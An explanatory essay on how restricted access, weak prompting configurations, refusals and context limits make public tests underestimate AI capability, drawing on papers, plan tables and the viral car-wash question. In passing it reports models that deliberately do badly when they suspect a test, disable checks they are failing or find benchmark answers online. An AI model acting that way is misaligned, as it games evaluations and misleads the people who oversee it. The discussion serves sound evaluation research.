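# How Restricted Access and Casual Testing Skew Public Estimates of AI Capability

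## What does a failed test show about what an AI system can do?

An estimate of AI capability is a judgement about which tasks an AI system can carry out, how reliably, and at what cost. The companies that build the most advanced systems make these estimates for their own use, with unreleased models and large computing budgets. Journalists, academics, officials and ordinary users mostly base theirs on easier tests, such as typing a question once into a free chatbot or last year's model. If the answer is wrong, people often repeat the result as a fact about what "AI" cannot do. Whether that conclusion follows depends on which system the person tested, and how.

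### The parts of a test

The core of the system being tested is a *model*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a developer sets by training on data. Language models take in and produce text in *tokens*, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The text a person supplies is the *prompt*. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens that a model, or the product built on it, can take into account at once. Anything outside the window does not affect the answer.

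Most people use an AI model only through a *product*, such as the ChatGPT app, which adds hidden instructions, content filters and usage limits. Several products can use the same model, and a company can replace a product's model without changing the name users see.

Several settings change how a model works on a question. In a *reasoning mode*, the model writes out intermediate work before it answers, which generally improves results but costs more. *Tools* are outside functions the model can call, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A *scaffold* is software that supplies tools, keeps a memory and runs the model through repeated steps, so that it can work on a long task instead of replying once. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

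The *configuration* is everything a tester chooses around the model: the product version, prompt, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, budget and answer format. *Elicitation* is the work of finding a configuration in which the model performs a task as well as it can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. According to AISI, researchers estimate that such techniques improve performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

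Testers have not settled on common evaluation practices. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Two competent testers can therefore publish quite different scores for the same model without either making an arithmetic error.

### Performance and capability

Cognitive scientists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when a situation calls on that knowledge. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists showed infants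 a puppet show, the infants stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them.

Allowing for such constraints can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, his failure was much stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

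Some machine errors seem less absurd once the restrictions of the test are taken into account. Certain image-recognition networks label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they can answer only from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, the people agreed with the networks' labels more often than they would have by chance.

Ordinary output is a weak guide to what a language model could produce on request. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found no non-causal solutions to problems in 300 ordinary outputs from three commercial models. To rule out a missing capability, the study then used separate prompts that explicitly asked for such solutions. This check was not preregistered and the paper treats it as qualitative, but without it the 300 outputs would have shown only what the models produce by default.

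Competence in Firestone's sense is internal to the system, so nobody observes it directly. *Capability*, a more practical notion, is what a model can do in some realistic configuration within a stated cost. Knowledge that no realistic configuration could draw out within that cost would be competence but not capability.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a more exact philosophical account of capability. They start with a rule that many people apply without noticing, which is to test a model once, under one set of conditions, and conclude that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. This rule is unreliable because a single success may be luck, and a single failure may be due to the conditions, as when an expert on Ming vases misjudges a piece in a badly lit room. Even consistent success can mislead if the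 expert has seen all the vases before and remembers which were forgeries.

On one account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of questions whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. Producing such output counts as "trying", a term that isn't meant to imply that models have intentions, and there is a behavioural test for it. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer 57 is correct whether or not the model is adding. If the tester changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding will change its answer, while one that is repeating 57 will not. Rewording the sum should not change the answer.

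Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what it can do as deployed. If a perfect content filter blocked every harmful answer of a certain kind, the product could not give those answers, but the model inside it would still be able to produce them. A user who tests the product is testing the model and the filter together.

### The elicitation gap

These ideas fit into a short formula. Let s(M, T, c) be the success rate of model M on task T in configuration c, over enough trials for luck to average out. Each configuration has a cost, and B is the most that the user or tester will spend. The capability of M on T at cost B is the highest success rate among the configurations that B can pay for:

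C(M, T, B) = max s(M, T, c), over all c with cost(c) ≤ B

The *elicitation gap* of a test in configuration c₀ is the distance between that maximum and the score in the test:

gap = C(M, T, B) − s(M, T, c₀)

Configurations that supply the answer do not count, as the example with 57 illustrates. A yes-or-no judgment also requires a threshold for the success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes models' reasoning, likewise defines capability by the probability of success within a computing budget. It sets a minimum probability, δ, so that a lucky guess does not count as reliable solving.

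This example and its numbers are invented to show how the quantities vary. A tester gives a model a large set of shift-scheduling problems like those hospitals face, and tries four configurations.

| Configuration | Cost per problem | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt, default settings | $0.02 | 22% |
| Reasoning mode | $0.20 | 55% |
| Reasoning mode and a tool that runs code | $0.60 | 81% |
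| The same with four attempts and an automatic check | $3.00 | 93% |

With a budget of $1 per problem, capability is 81%, and someone who tried only the plain prompt has an elicitation gap of 59 percentage points. The gap grows to 71 points at $5 and vanishes at ten cents, because the plain prompt is the best configuration on the list within that budget. A gap therefore means little without a stated budget. A hospital that saves an hour of staff time on every schedule would gladly pay $3 per problem, while a company answering millions of free questions a day probably would not. The price per problem also excludes the afternoon an engineer spent building the last two set-ups, which a careful report would list separately.

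Testers never know every possible configuration, only the best one they found, so the gap they measure is normally smaller than the true one. But chance can also make the measured gap too large. Suppose ten configurations each have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tries each one on 20 questions. The best of the ten will typically get 13 or 14 right by chance alone, which will look like an improvement.

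The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of questions and report the score on another. Outside testers can find this advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. It calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

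### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

An AI system's capability is the best performance it can achieve. One good score therefore establishes that the system can do at least that well, but one bad score alone is weak evidence of how much better it could do.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but a failed one sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way of telling whether they have got the best out of the system. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a type of memory error in software) in CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. When Project Naptime ran the same model in a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them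 when allowed several. Treating the 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by at least 66 percentage points.

A success is evidence of ability only if the model achieved it fairly. NAAIMES warns of models that found the benchmark's answers online, disabled the checks they were failing, or came across solution files left in the test environment. Luck can also produce a success on some tasks. A correct answer to a four-option question is weak evidence because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, but nobody writes a long working program by accident. A single success shows that a model has an ability, but not how reliable that ability is.

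A model can fail a test for many reasons. It may have had an unlucky run, the question may have been ambiguous, or the scoring program may have misread a correct answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis. The test set-up can also cause a failure if a document is missing, a tool crashes or the token budget runs out. The cause may also lie in the model itself, which may, for instance, deliberately do badly when the input suggests a test.

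How much a failure should lower the estimated probability that a model has an ability depends on how good the test was. Suppose a set-up would bring out the ability with probability q if the model had it, and a model without the ability always fails. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is present by 1 − q. If the probability starts at 50%, a failure in a careless set-up, with q at 0.1, lowers it to about 47%, which is hardly worth reporting. A failure in a very good set-up, with q at 0.9, lowers it to about 9%. Eight failures in middling set-ups, each with q at 0.3, lower it to about 5%, but only if the set-ups would fail for unrelated reasons. Eight rewordings of a prompt that all leave out the same necessary document provide little more evidence than one.

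Nobody knows q exactly, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing why readers need the details of the set-up before they can give a failure any weight. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. Without such details, a capability claim "is really just a claim about a testing configuration", according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI studies.

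### Can anyone still say "cannot"?

A sceptic may object that this reasoning makes it impossible to show that a model cannot do something. Whenever a model fails a test, a defender can reply that the tester should have used another prompt.

The objection has some merit, but it applies to a different claim from the one it names. One fair and repeatable success is enough to refute "This model cannot do T." No experiment could refute the defender's claim that some configuration, somewhere, would work. Once a budget B and a threshold are stated, the defender has to produce a configuration that reaches the threshold within B. The sceptic can make the modest but checkable claim that a listed search within B did not find one.

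*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports the "cannot" in its title with a list of the prompting methods that failed. The task was to produce random draws from a given probability distribution, one draw per request. The researchers tried eight ways of asking, including a plain request, feedback on earlier errors, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match with the target and 1 for no overlap. All eight scored between 0.43 and 0.52. When the researchers instead asked the model to describe the distribution in a single reply, the distance fell to 0.03. Eight prompting methods are not enough to establish the title's claim about a whole class of models, but the list lets skeptical readers see what remains to be tested, such as whether a random-number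 tool would solve the problem.

Some claims that an AI system lacks an ability can be established without trying to elicit that ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. The paper adds that arguments based on a missing tool or input get weaker as systems become more autonomous, because a more autonomous system might obtain what it lacks.

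A failed test is stronger evidence of inability when other explanations for the failure have been ruled out. Firestone describes work by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine performed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing measurable from a million. Blurry vision could not explain the result, there were only two possible answers, and the images were simple enough that ducklings and pigeons manage similar tasks. This is good evidence that the networks cannot do the task, and Firestone treats it as such while allowing that some other test might yet reveal the ability. A footnote mentions that another group found a solution by inefficient brute force, so the best-supported claim is that networks of this type cannot learn the task efficiently.

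Barnett and Thiergart argue that a bounded search is not enough in some settings. They accept that for misuse by people, testers need only consider what people can draw out of a model. Even then, testers must outdo the attackers, some of whom are states with budgets far larger than the budget B in any published study. An AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had found. A failed search within a modest budget can therefore be enough for a shopper or an employer to conclude that a system cannot do a task, but a safety guarantee requires much stronger evidence.

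### Three errors

Public verdicts on AI go wrong through three separate errors, and one sentence in a newspaper can contain all of them.

*Testing a weaker model* means drawing conclusions about the best available system from an older, smaller or free one. *Testing a model in a weak configuration* means reporting the score from one set-up as the model's capability. The two add up. If N is the strongest model available and M the one tested, then:

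C(N, T, B) − s(M, T, c₀) = [C(N, T, B) − C(M, T, B)] + [C(M, T, B) − s(M, T, c₀)]

The first bracket is the loss from using the weaker model, and the second is the elicitation gap. In the invented scheduling problems with a budget of $1, suppose that a newer model reaches 94% in its best configuration. The tester who reported 22% was then 72 points below what was possible, 13 of them because of the model and 59 because of the set-up. Access to the newer model recovers only the 13 points, so someone who pays for it but types the same plain prompt may see little improvement.

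*Generalising from one test to all AI* is a logical mistake. "AI cannot do T" means that no model reaches the threshold in any configuration within the budget. A single test gives one score for one model in one configuration, so the claim can be false even when the test was sound. Firestone recounts that many image networks answered "elephant" when shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, and that researchers took this as a sign of a deep difference between artificial and biological vision. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer gave the object away, and those networks classified by shape. This showed that the conclusion about networks in general was wrong. The finding about the original networks still stands, because on Harding and Sharadin's way of counting, retraining produces a new model.

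## Which versions of AI can the public and outside testers use?

Someone who wants to test the best AI system may be unable to use it. Companies keep some models for their own staff, offer others to selected organisations, and divide the rest among paid and free plans. Each of these levels of access is an *access tier*. A tester's tier limits what they can find, however skilled they are, because no prompt will make a small free model as capable as the strongest one.

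In late 2026, two people who say they "asked ChatGPT" may have used quite different systems. One used the free plan and got GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The other pays $200 a month and chose GPT-6 Astra.

### Internal models and restricted previews

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nobody outside OpenAI could have elicited this result because the model was not available to them. A mathematician who failed to get new results from public models that spring might have reported the failures accurately and still underestimated what AI could do.

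Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, but they can't tell from the proof how many other problems the model failed to solve or what the attempts cost. Many other abilities produce nothing outsiders can check so easily. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150.

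AI companies release some models to selected organisations first, or only to them. Axios' July 2026 article *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners before releasing it more widely. Anthropic let only a small number of trusted organisations use Mythos, a more powerful relative of its Fable model. Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June under US export controls, so outside testers had to wait or switch models.

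In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If Anthropic finishes a stronger model during the pause, outsiders will be able to test it only if the company gives them early access, as it might to government institutes.

### The programming interface and open weights

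Outside testers have more control when they use a *programming interface* (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model. They can choose the model and its settings, and they pay for what they use. OpenAI's API offers all three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Anthropic sells Fable through its API at standard rates. A researcher with a modest budget can therefore test a much stronger model than the one in the free app.

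*Open-weight* models give testers still more control, because anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot withdraw or update a downloaded copy, which makes a test easier to repeat. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models in capability by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

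### What the consumer plans include

Consumer plans differ in the models they include and in what happens when a user reaches a limit.

| Plan | Models in the chat app | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | GPT-5.6 Luna, with an optional "Think" button | No cap on everyday text chats; uploads, data analysis and image creation each stop until a reset |
| ChatGPT Go | The same model and button | The same, with higher limits on tools |
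| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-6 Sol, up to the "High" thinking level | May continue with another model |
| ChatGPT Pro, $200 | GPT-6 Sol at every level, and GPT-6 Astra | Switches from Astra to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking |
| Claude Free | Sonnet and Haiku | Wait for a reset, every five hours |
| Claude Pro | Adds Opus; Fable costs extra | Fable needs paid credits from the first message |
| Claude Max and Ultra | Adds Fable, for up to half the weekly allowance | Buy credits or choose another model |
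| Gemini, no subscription | Fast, with "basic access" to Thinking and Pro | Continue the same chat on Fast |
| Google AI Pro | Fast, 300 Thinking prompts and 100 Pro prompts a day | Continue the same chat on Fast |
| Google AI Ultra | Fast, 1,500 Thinking and 500 Pro prompts a day, and 10 for Deep Think | Continue the same chat on Fast |

The ChatGPT terms come from OpenAI's help pages, including *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, as they stood in autumn 2026, when OpenAI was still rolling out GPT-6 to some paying customers. The Claude terms come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* and *Choosing the right Claude model*, except for the five-hour reset, which comes from an older page, *About Free Claude Usage*. The Gemini limits are the ones Google listed in May, before it released Gemini 4. Plans also differ in the maximum document length they accept.

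A subscription does not guarantee a stronger model. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, the Think button runs on Luna in both the free plan and the paid Go plan. Go subscribers mainly get higher limits on tools and a longer memory.

The models available to a user can also differ between tools on the same account. A Plus subscriber cannot choose GPT-6 Astra in the chat window but can use it in Work and Codex, OpenAI's separate tools for longer tasks and programming. Free users get Luna in chat and the mid-range Terra in Codex. Someone who tests only the chat window may miss the best model their plan includes.

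Message caps are a particular problem for careful testers. OpenAI limits Business Standard users to 15 messages a month with its Pro models. At that rate, running a 100-question test once would take seven months, so a tester will be tempted to ask only ten questions or use a weaker model. Under Google's May limits, an Ultra subscriber could have run the same test on Deep Think in ten days.

Automatic switching between models can distort a test's results without interrupting the test. Under a rule from mid-2026, OpenAI moved Plus and Go users from GPT-5.5 to a smaller "mini" version after 160 messages in three hours. Anyone who asked 200 questions in that time would have got the last 40 answers from the mini version, so the overall score would not have accurately measured either model.

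Epoch AI's scores for an earlier family, GPT-5.4, give a rough idea of how much a smaller version loses. The standard model scores 156.1, mini 148.7 and nano, the smallest, 146.2. The drop from the standard model to mini is nearly as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight months. The expensive Pro version scores 157.7, so on this scale, moving from mini to the standard model gains more than moving from the standard model to Pro.

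These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI puts mini between 145.7 and 155.9 and the standard model between 153.4 and 164.0, so the two ranges overlap. It also gives each model a single score regardless of its reasoning setting, so the comparison leaves out whatever a user loses by keeping reasoning off.

Free plans sometimes offer models nearly as capable as those on paid plans. In June 2026, according to Engadget's *Claude AI*, free Claude users got Sonnet 4.6 by default and could raise its effort setting. Epoch AI scores that model at 152.6, less than four points below Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released for paying customers in April. But free access is the least stable. Anthropic varies the number of free messages with demand, and Google warns that it may limit people without a Pro or Ultra plan first when capacity is short.

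### How many people use the stronger versions?

Most ChatGPT users do not pay. Axios reports more than 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about 6%, figures OpenAI first gave in February 2026. By early December, OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying users among more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 8%, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews that cites Bloomberg. Some paying users may be on the Go plan, which has the same chat model as the free plan.

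Few people have used reasoning modes, even among those who could choose them. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a *router*, software that decided which model should answer a question. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day was rising from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users, who were already paying for reasoning models, from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, took this as a sign that few people had ever used the old menu to switch models. Altman's figures count single days, so the share who had ever tried a reasoning model must have been higher.

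OpenAI then withdrew the router from the people least likely to choose a reasoning mode themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that free and Go accounts got the quick GPT-5.2 Instant by default from December 2025, and its headline gives cost as the reason. The Decoder puts more weight on most users' unwillingness to wait the several minutes that reasoning models can take to answer.

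In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users the Think button and made Luna their default model, with 62% fewer factual errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. Users still have to press the button themselves. A button beside the message box may attract more people than a menu of model names did, so Altman's figure of under 1% is not a reliable estimate of how many press it now.

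### Voice modes and AI in search

In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although people may reasonably assume that an AI they can talk to is a company's most advanced. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024, which Willison took to mean that the model was from the GPT-4o era. Epoch AI scores the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.4, about 27 points below GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released a month before Willison's note. If the voice model was about as good as that version of GPT-4o, the gap between it and GPT-5.4 was more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

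Willison's observation no longer holds for everyone. Since September 2026, voice mode has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, depending on the user's plan, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). The same update moved Go subscribers to a smaller voice model, GPT-Live-1 mini. Engadget's *ChatGPT* noted that this model was already the default for free accounts in August.

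Many people come across AI without choosing to use it. Axios mentions search summaries, customer-service bots and invisible features inside apps. A person who reads a bad search summary may not know which model wrote it, and usually can't choose a better one.

### Karpathy's two explanations

Willison was responding to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had written that people's understanding of AI differed more and more. Karpathy's first explanation was that people had access to different versions of it. The free voice mode got very simple questions wrong in social media videos, while OpenAI's best paid coding agent could work for an hour to restructure a whole code base, or find and exploit security flaws.

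Karpathy's second explanation was the kind of work people do. He argued that progress had been fastest in technical fields for two reasons. Programming gives developers a clear training signal because a program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas an essay is much harder to score. Technical work is also more valuable to business customers, so AI companies put more of their staff on it. If Karpathy is right, a person who buys the best plan and uses it for letters and recipes may correctly notice little improvement in those tasks.

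This explanation comes from an informed observer, and the available usage figures cannot confirm it. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that the typical power user uses seven times as much "thinking power" as the typical user. OpenAI, which sells that computing power, presents this difference as part of a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and the value most people get from it. But power users may have more work that suits AI. The figure does not show how much a casual user would gain from the same settings.

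Public opinion raises the same difficulty. Axios reports the divide in access alongside Pew Research findings that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 16% expect it to benefit society over the next 20 years. Those percentages cover all Americans, so they cannot show whether better access would change anyone's mind. If a survey found that subscribers were more impressed than free users, better access might not be the reason, because people who already find AI useful are more likely to pay for it. A better study would give paid plans to a random half of a group of free users and compare the two halves' opinions some months later.

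### The car-wash question

A question that went viral in 2026 shows how much of an AI's failure can be due to access. In February, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. IBM describes a wider reaction split between sceptics, who saw confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, and defenders, who blamed the testers for leaving out information.

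Larger tests found the same mistake in most models. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model through a service that his company, Opper, sells to developers. On a single run, 11 models correctly answered "drive". When he asked each model ten times, only five were right every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never. A separate firm gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose "drive".

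Repeating the test changed the results for several models. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single run but wrong on all ten repeat runs. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong on the single run but right on six of the ten repeats.

Weak models alone cannot explain these results. GPT-5.2, released only in December, was wrong on all ten runs, and so was every Claude model except Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older Google model, was right on all ten. But Wunderlich used each company's default settings, so the test does not show how the models would have done with more reasoning.

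In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks put a slightly reworded question to consumer apps in May 2026, with reasoning on and off, asking it once per configuration. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. Every GPT model except 5.4 passed with reasoning on. ChatGPT had answered free users without reasoning by default since December, so they were more likely to see the mistake than subscribers who had turned reasoning on.

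Reasoning did not always help. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three modes. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in its default Auto mode, which chooses how long to think, but passed in both Fast and Expert. Because Horrocks ran each configuration only once, some of these differences may be luck. Later models may also have passed because companies trained them on the question, which was famous by May. Horrocks raises this possibility about Claude.

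Even a correct answer is ambiguous. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may answer "drive" because it took into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card separates the two. A model that reasoned about whether the car was needed should answer "walk", while one that tends to recommend driving will answer "drive" again.

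Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, covering many everyday situations, and defined a score called *selectivity*:

S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when a hidden requirement makes it necessary, and p(R) is how often it chooses the same action after a small edit removes the requirement. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers "drive" scores 0.

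| | Requirement present, p(A) | Requirement removed, p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. Even so, the results contradict both camps. The best models do notice hidden requirements of this kind, so "AI can't do it" is false as a general claim. But nine of the ten models tested were less selective than people, and ordinary scoring, which counts only p(A), overstated the performance of all ten.

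Researchers disagree about what the remaining failures mean. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. The researchers kept questions that had already fooled a strong model, so the results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. When a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, they asked again without the misleading task, and the model usually showed the relevant knowledge. They attribute the failure to elicitation rather than a lack of competence.

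In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 runs when the prompt contained only a short set of instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts, it was right in none of 20 runs with one and six of 20 with the other. Free Claude users had this model in June, so in this test the right answer depended on the prompt and did not require a paid plan.

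Li and colleagues are more doubtful about prompting. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 percentage points on their earlier, unpaired test but did not improve the model's selectivity on the paired questions. The prompt seems to have made the model more cautious in general. This objection applies less to the Sonnet result, because all 100 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Asking the gift-card question with the same prompt would settle whether the model can also say "walk" when walking is right.

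### Refusals scored as failures

Safety filters can also make a model look less able than it is. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 may refuse some higher-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity or put them through extra checks, and that these safeguards occasionally affect legitimate requests. A person testing what a model knows about computer security is quite likely to trigger the safeguards.

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 security questions. The model refuses 30 and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly. If refusals count as failures, the score is 56%, which fairly describes what a customer gets. If the tester leaves out the refusals, the score is 80%, which may be too high because the refused questions could be the hardest. With the filter removed, the model might have answered anywhere from none to all of those 30 correctly, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

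Benchmarks differ in how they treat answers that are neither right nor wrong, even when no safety filters are involved. Wu and colleagues label unexplained refusals separately from their three kinds of failure, but these refusals still lower the success rate because the researchers divide by all the questions. Li and colleagues drop any reply that does not choose one of the two options. That made little difference in their study, where at least 99.3% of each model's replies were usable, but the same rule would raise the score by 24 points on a security test with 30 refusals.

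## What happens when inputs, outputs or answers are cut short?

Length limits and answer formats can make a model look less able than it is, and they are often harder to notice than a refusal. A product may pass only part of a document to the model, or the model may run out of room before it finishes its answer. A test may accept only a letter from A to D, even when the model would have given the right advice in its own words. But people sometimes blame a limit that the model never reached, so each case needs checking.

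### How a chat product handles a long document

A chatbot can accept a file that is too long for its model to read at once. ChatGPT takes text files of up to 2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, which is about five times the largest context window in the app. Products differ in how they deal with the excess, but the process usually goes roughly like this:

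1. The product extracts the text from the file. Images may disappear at this point. In mid-2026 only ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, could process images inside PDFs. In all other cases ChatGPT kept the text and discarded the images, according to OpenAI's *File uploads FAQ*, so the model never received a report's charts.
2. The product counts the tokens and works out how many will fit. The document shares the context window with hidden instructions, earlier messages and the answer itself.
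3. If the document is too long, the product puts only part of it in the window. A user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Knowledge file upload limitations*, quotes the company's rule for Enterprise: the model gets the first 110,000 tokens of a longer document, counted from the beginning.
4. The rest goes only to what OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* calls a private search index. Software of this kind typically splits the text into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt.
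5. As the conversation grows, some products drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. The model then has no access to any detail that the summary leaves out.

Suppose someone uploads a 300-page file of contracts to ChatGPT Enterprise. At 500 words a page and four tokens for every three words, the file is about 200,000 tokens long. The model gets the first 165 pages in full and only search results from the other 135. If the user asks when one supplier's contract ends, the search will probably find the right passage, even on page 250. If the user asks how many contracts have no end date, the search is little help, because it can't match a clause that isn't there and a few excerpts aren't enough for a count. The model may still give a confident number based on the pages it has. The user, who can see the file's name in the chat, may reasonably conclude that AI cannot understand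 contracts.

A simple check is to paste in only the relevant pages and ask again. If the answer is now right, missing text was probably the problem. Another common check is to hide an odd sentence near the end of the document and ask the model to find it. This is less reliable because a search can find the sentence even when most of the document is outside the context window.

The limits vary widely between plans. The page counts in this table use the same assumptions as the example.

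| Product and plan | Limit in tokens | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, no subscription | 32,000 | 48 |
| Gemini app, Google AI Plus | 128,000 | 190 |
| Gemini app, Google AI Pro and Ultra | 1,000,000 | 1,500 |
| ChatGPT, Instant mode, depending on plan | 27,000–128,000 | 40–190 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning modes, depending on plan | 256,000–400,000 | 380–600 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, uploaded files | 110,000 | 165 |
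| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 through the API | 1,050,000 | 1,575 |

Google listed these Gemini figures in April 2026, before it released Gemini 4. The ChatGPT Enterprise figure comes from OpenAI. The other ChatGPT figures come from AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Character and Word Limits*, a software vendor's guide that attributes them to OpenAI's documentation.

In the worst case, a product cuts the 300-page file at its limit and doesn't search the rest. A model that answers every question correctly when it has the relevant pages would score 100% through the API. In the product, if each answer is on one page and all pages are equally likely, the same model would score 55% with a limit of 110,000 tokens and 16% with a limit of 32,000. If each question needs two unrelated pages, the scores fall to about 30% and 3%. Search would recover some of the lost points, mostly on questions about a single passage.

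Pasting the text into the chat doesn't always avoid the problem. On the Plus, Pro and Business plans, ChatGPT turns any pasted text over 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 English words, into an attachment. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI did this partly to stop long pastes from using up the context window. Users can undo it by choosing "Show in text field", but a tester who doesn't notice the attachment may be testing ChatGPT's file handling.

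### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Output limits were central to one of the best-known arguments about AI in 2025. That June, a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that leading reasoning models failed completely once a puzzle passed a certain size. They used four kinds of puzzle because they could make each one harder without changing its rules:

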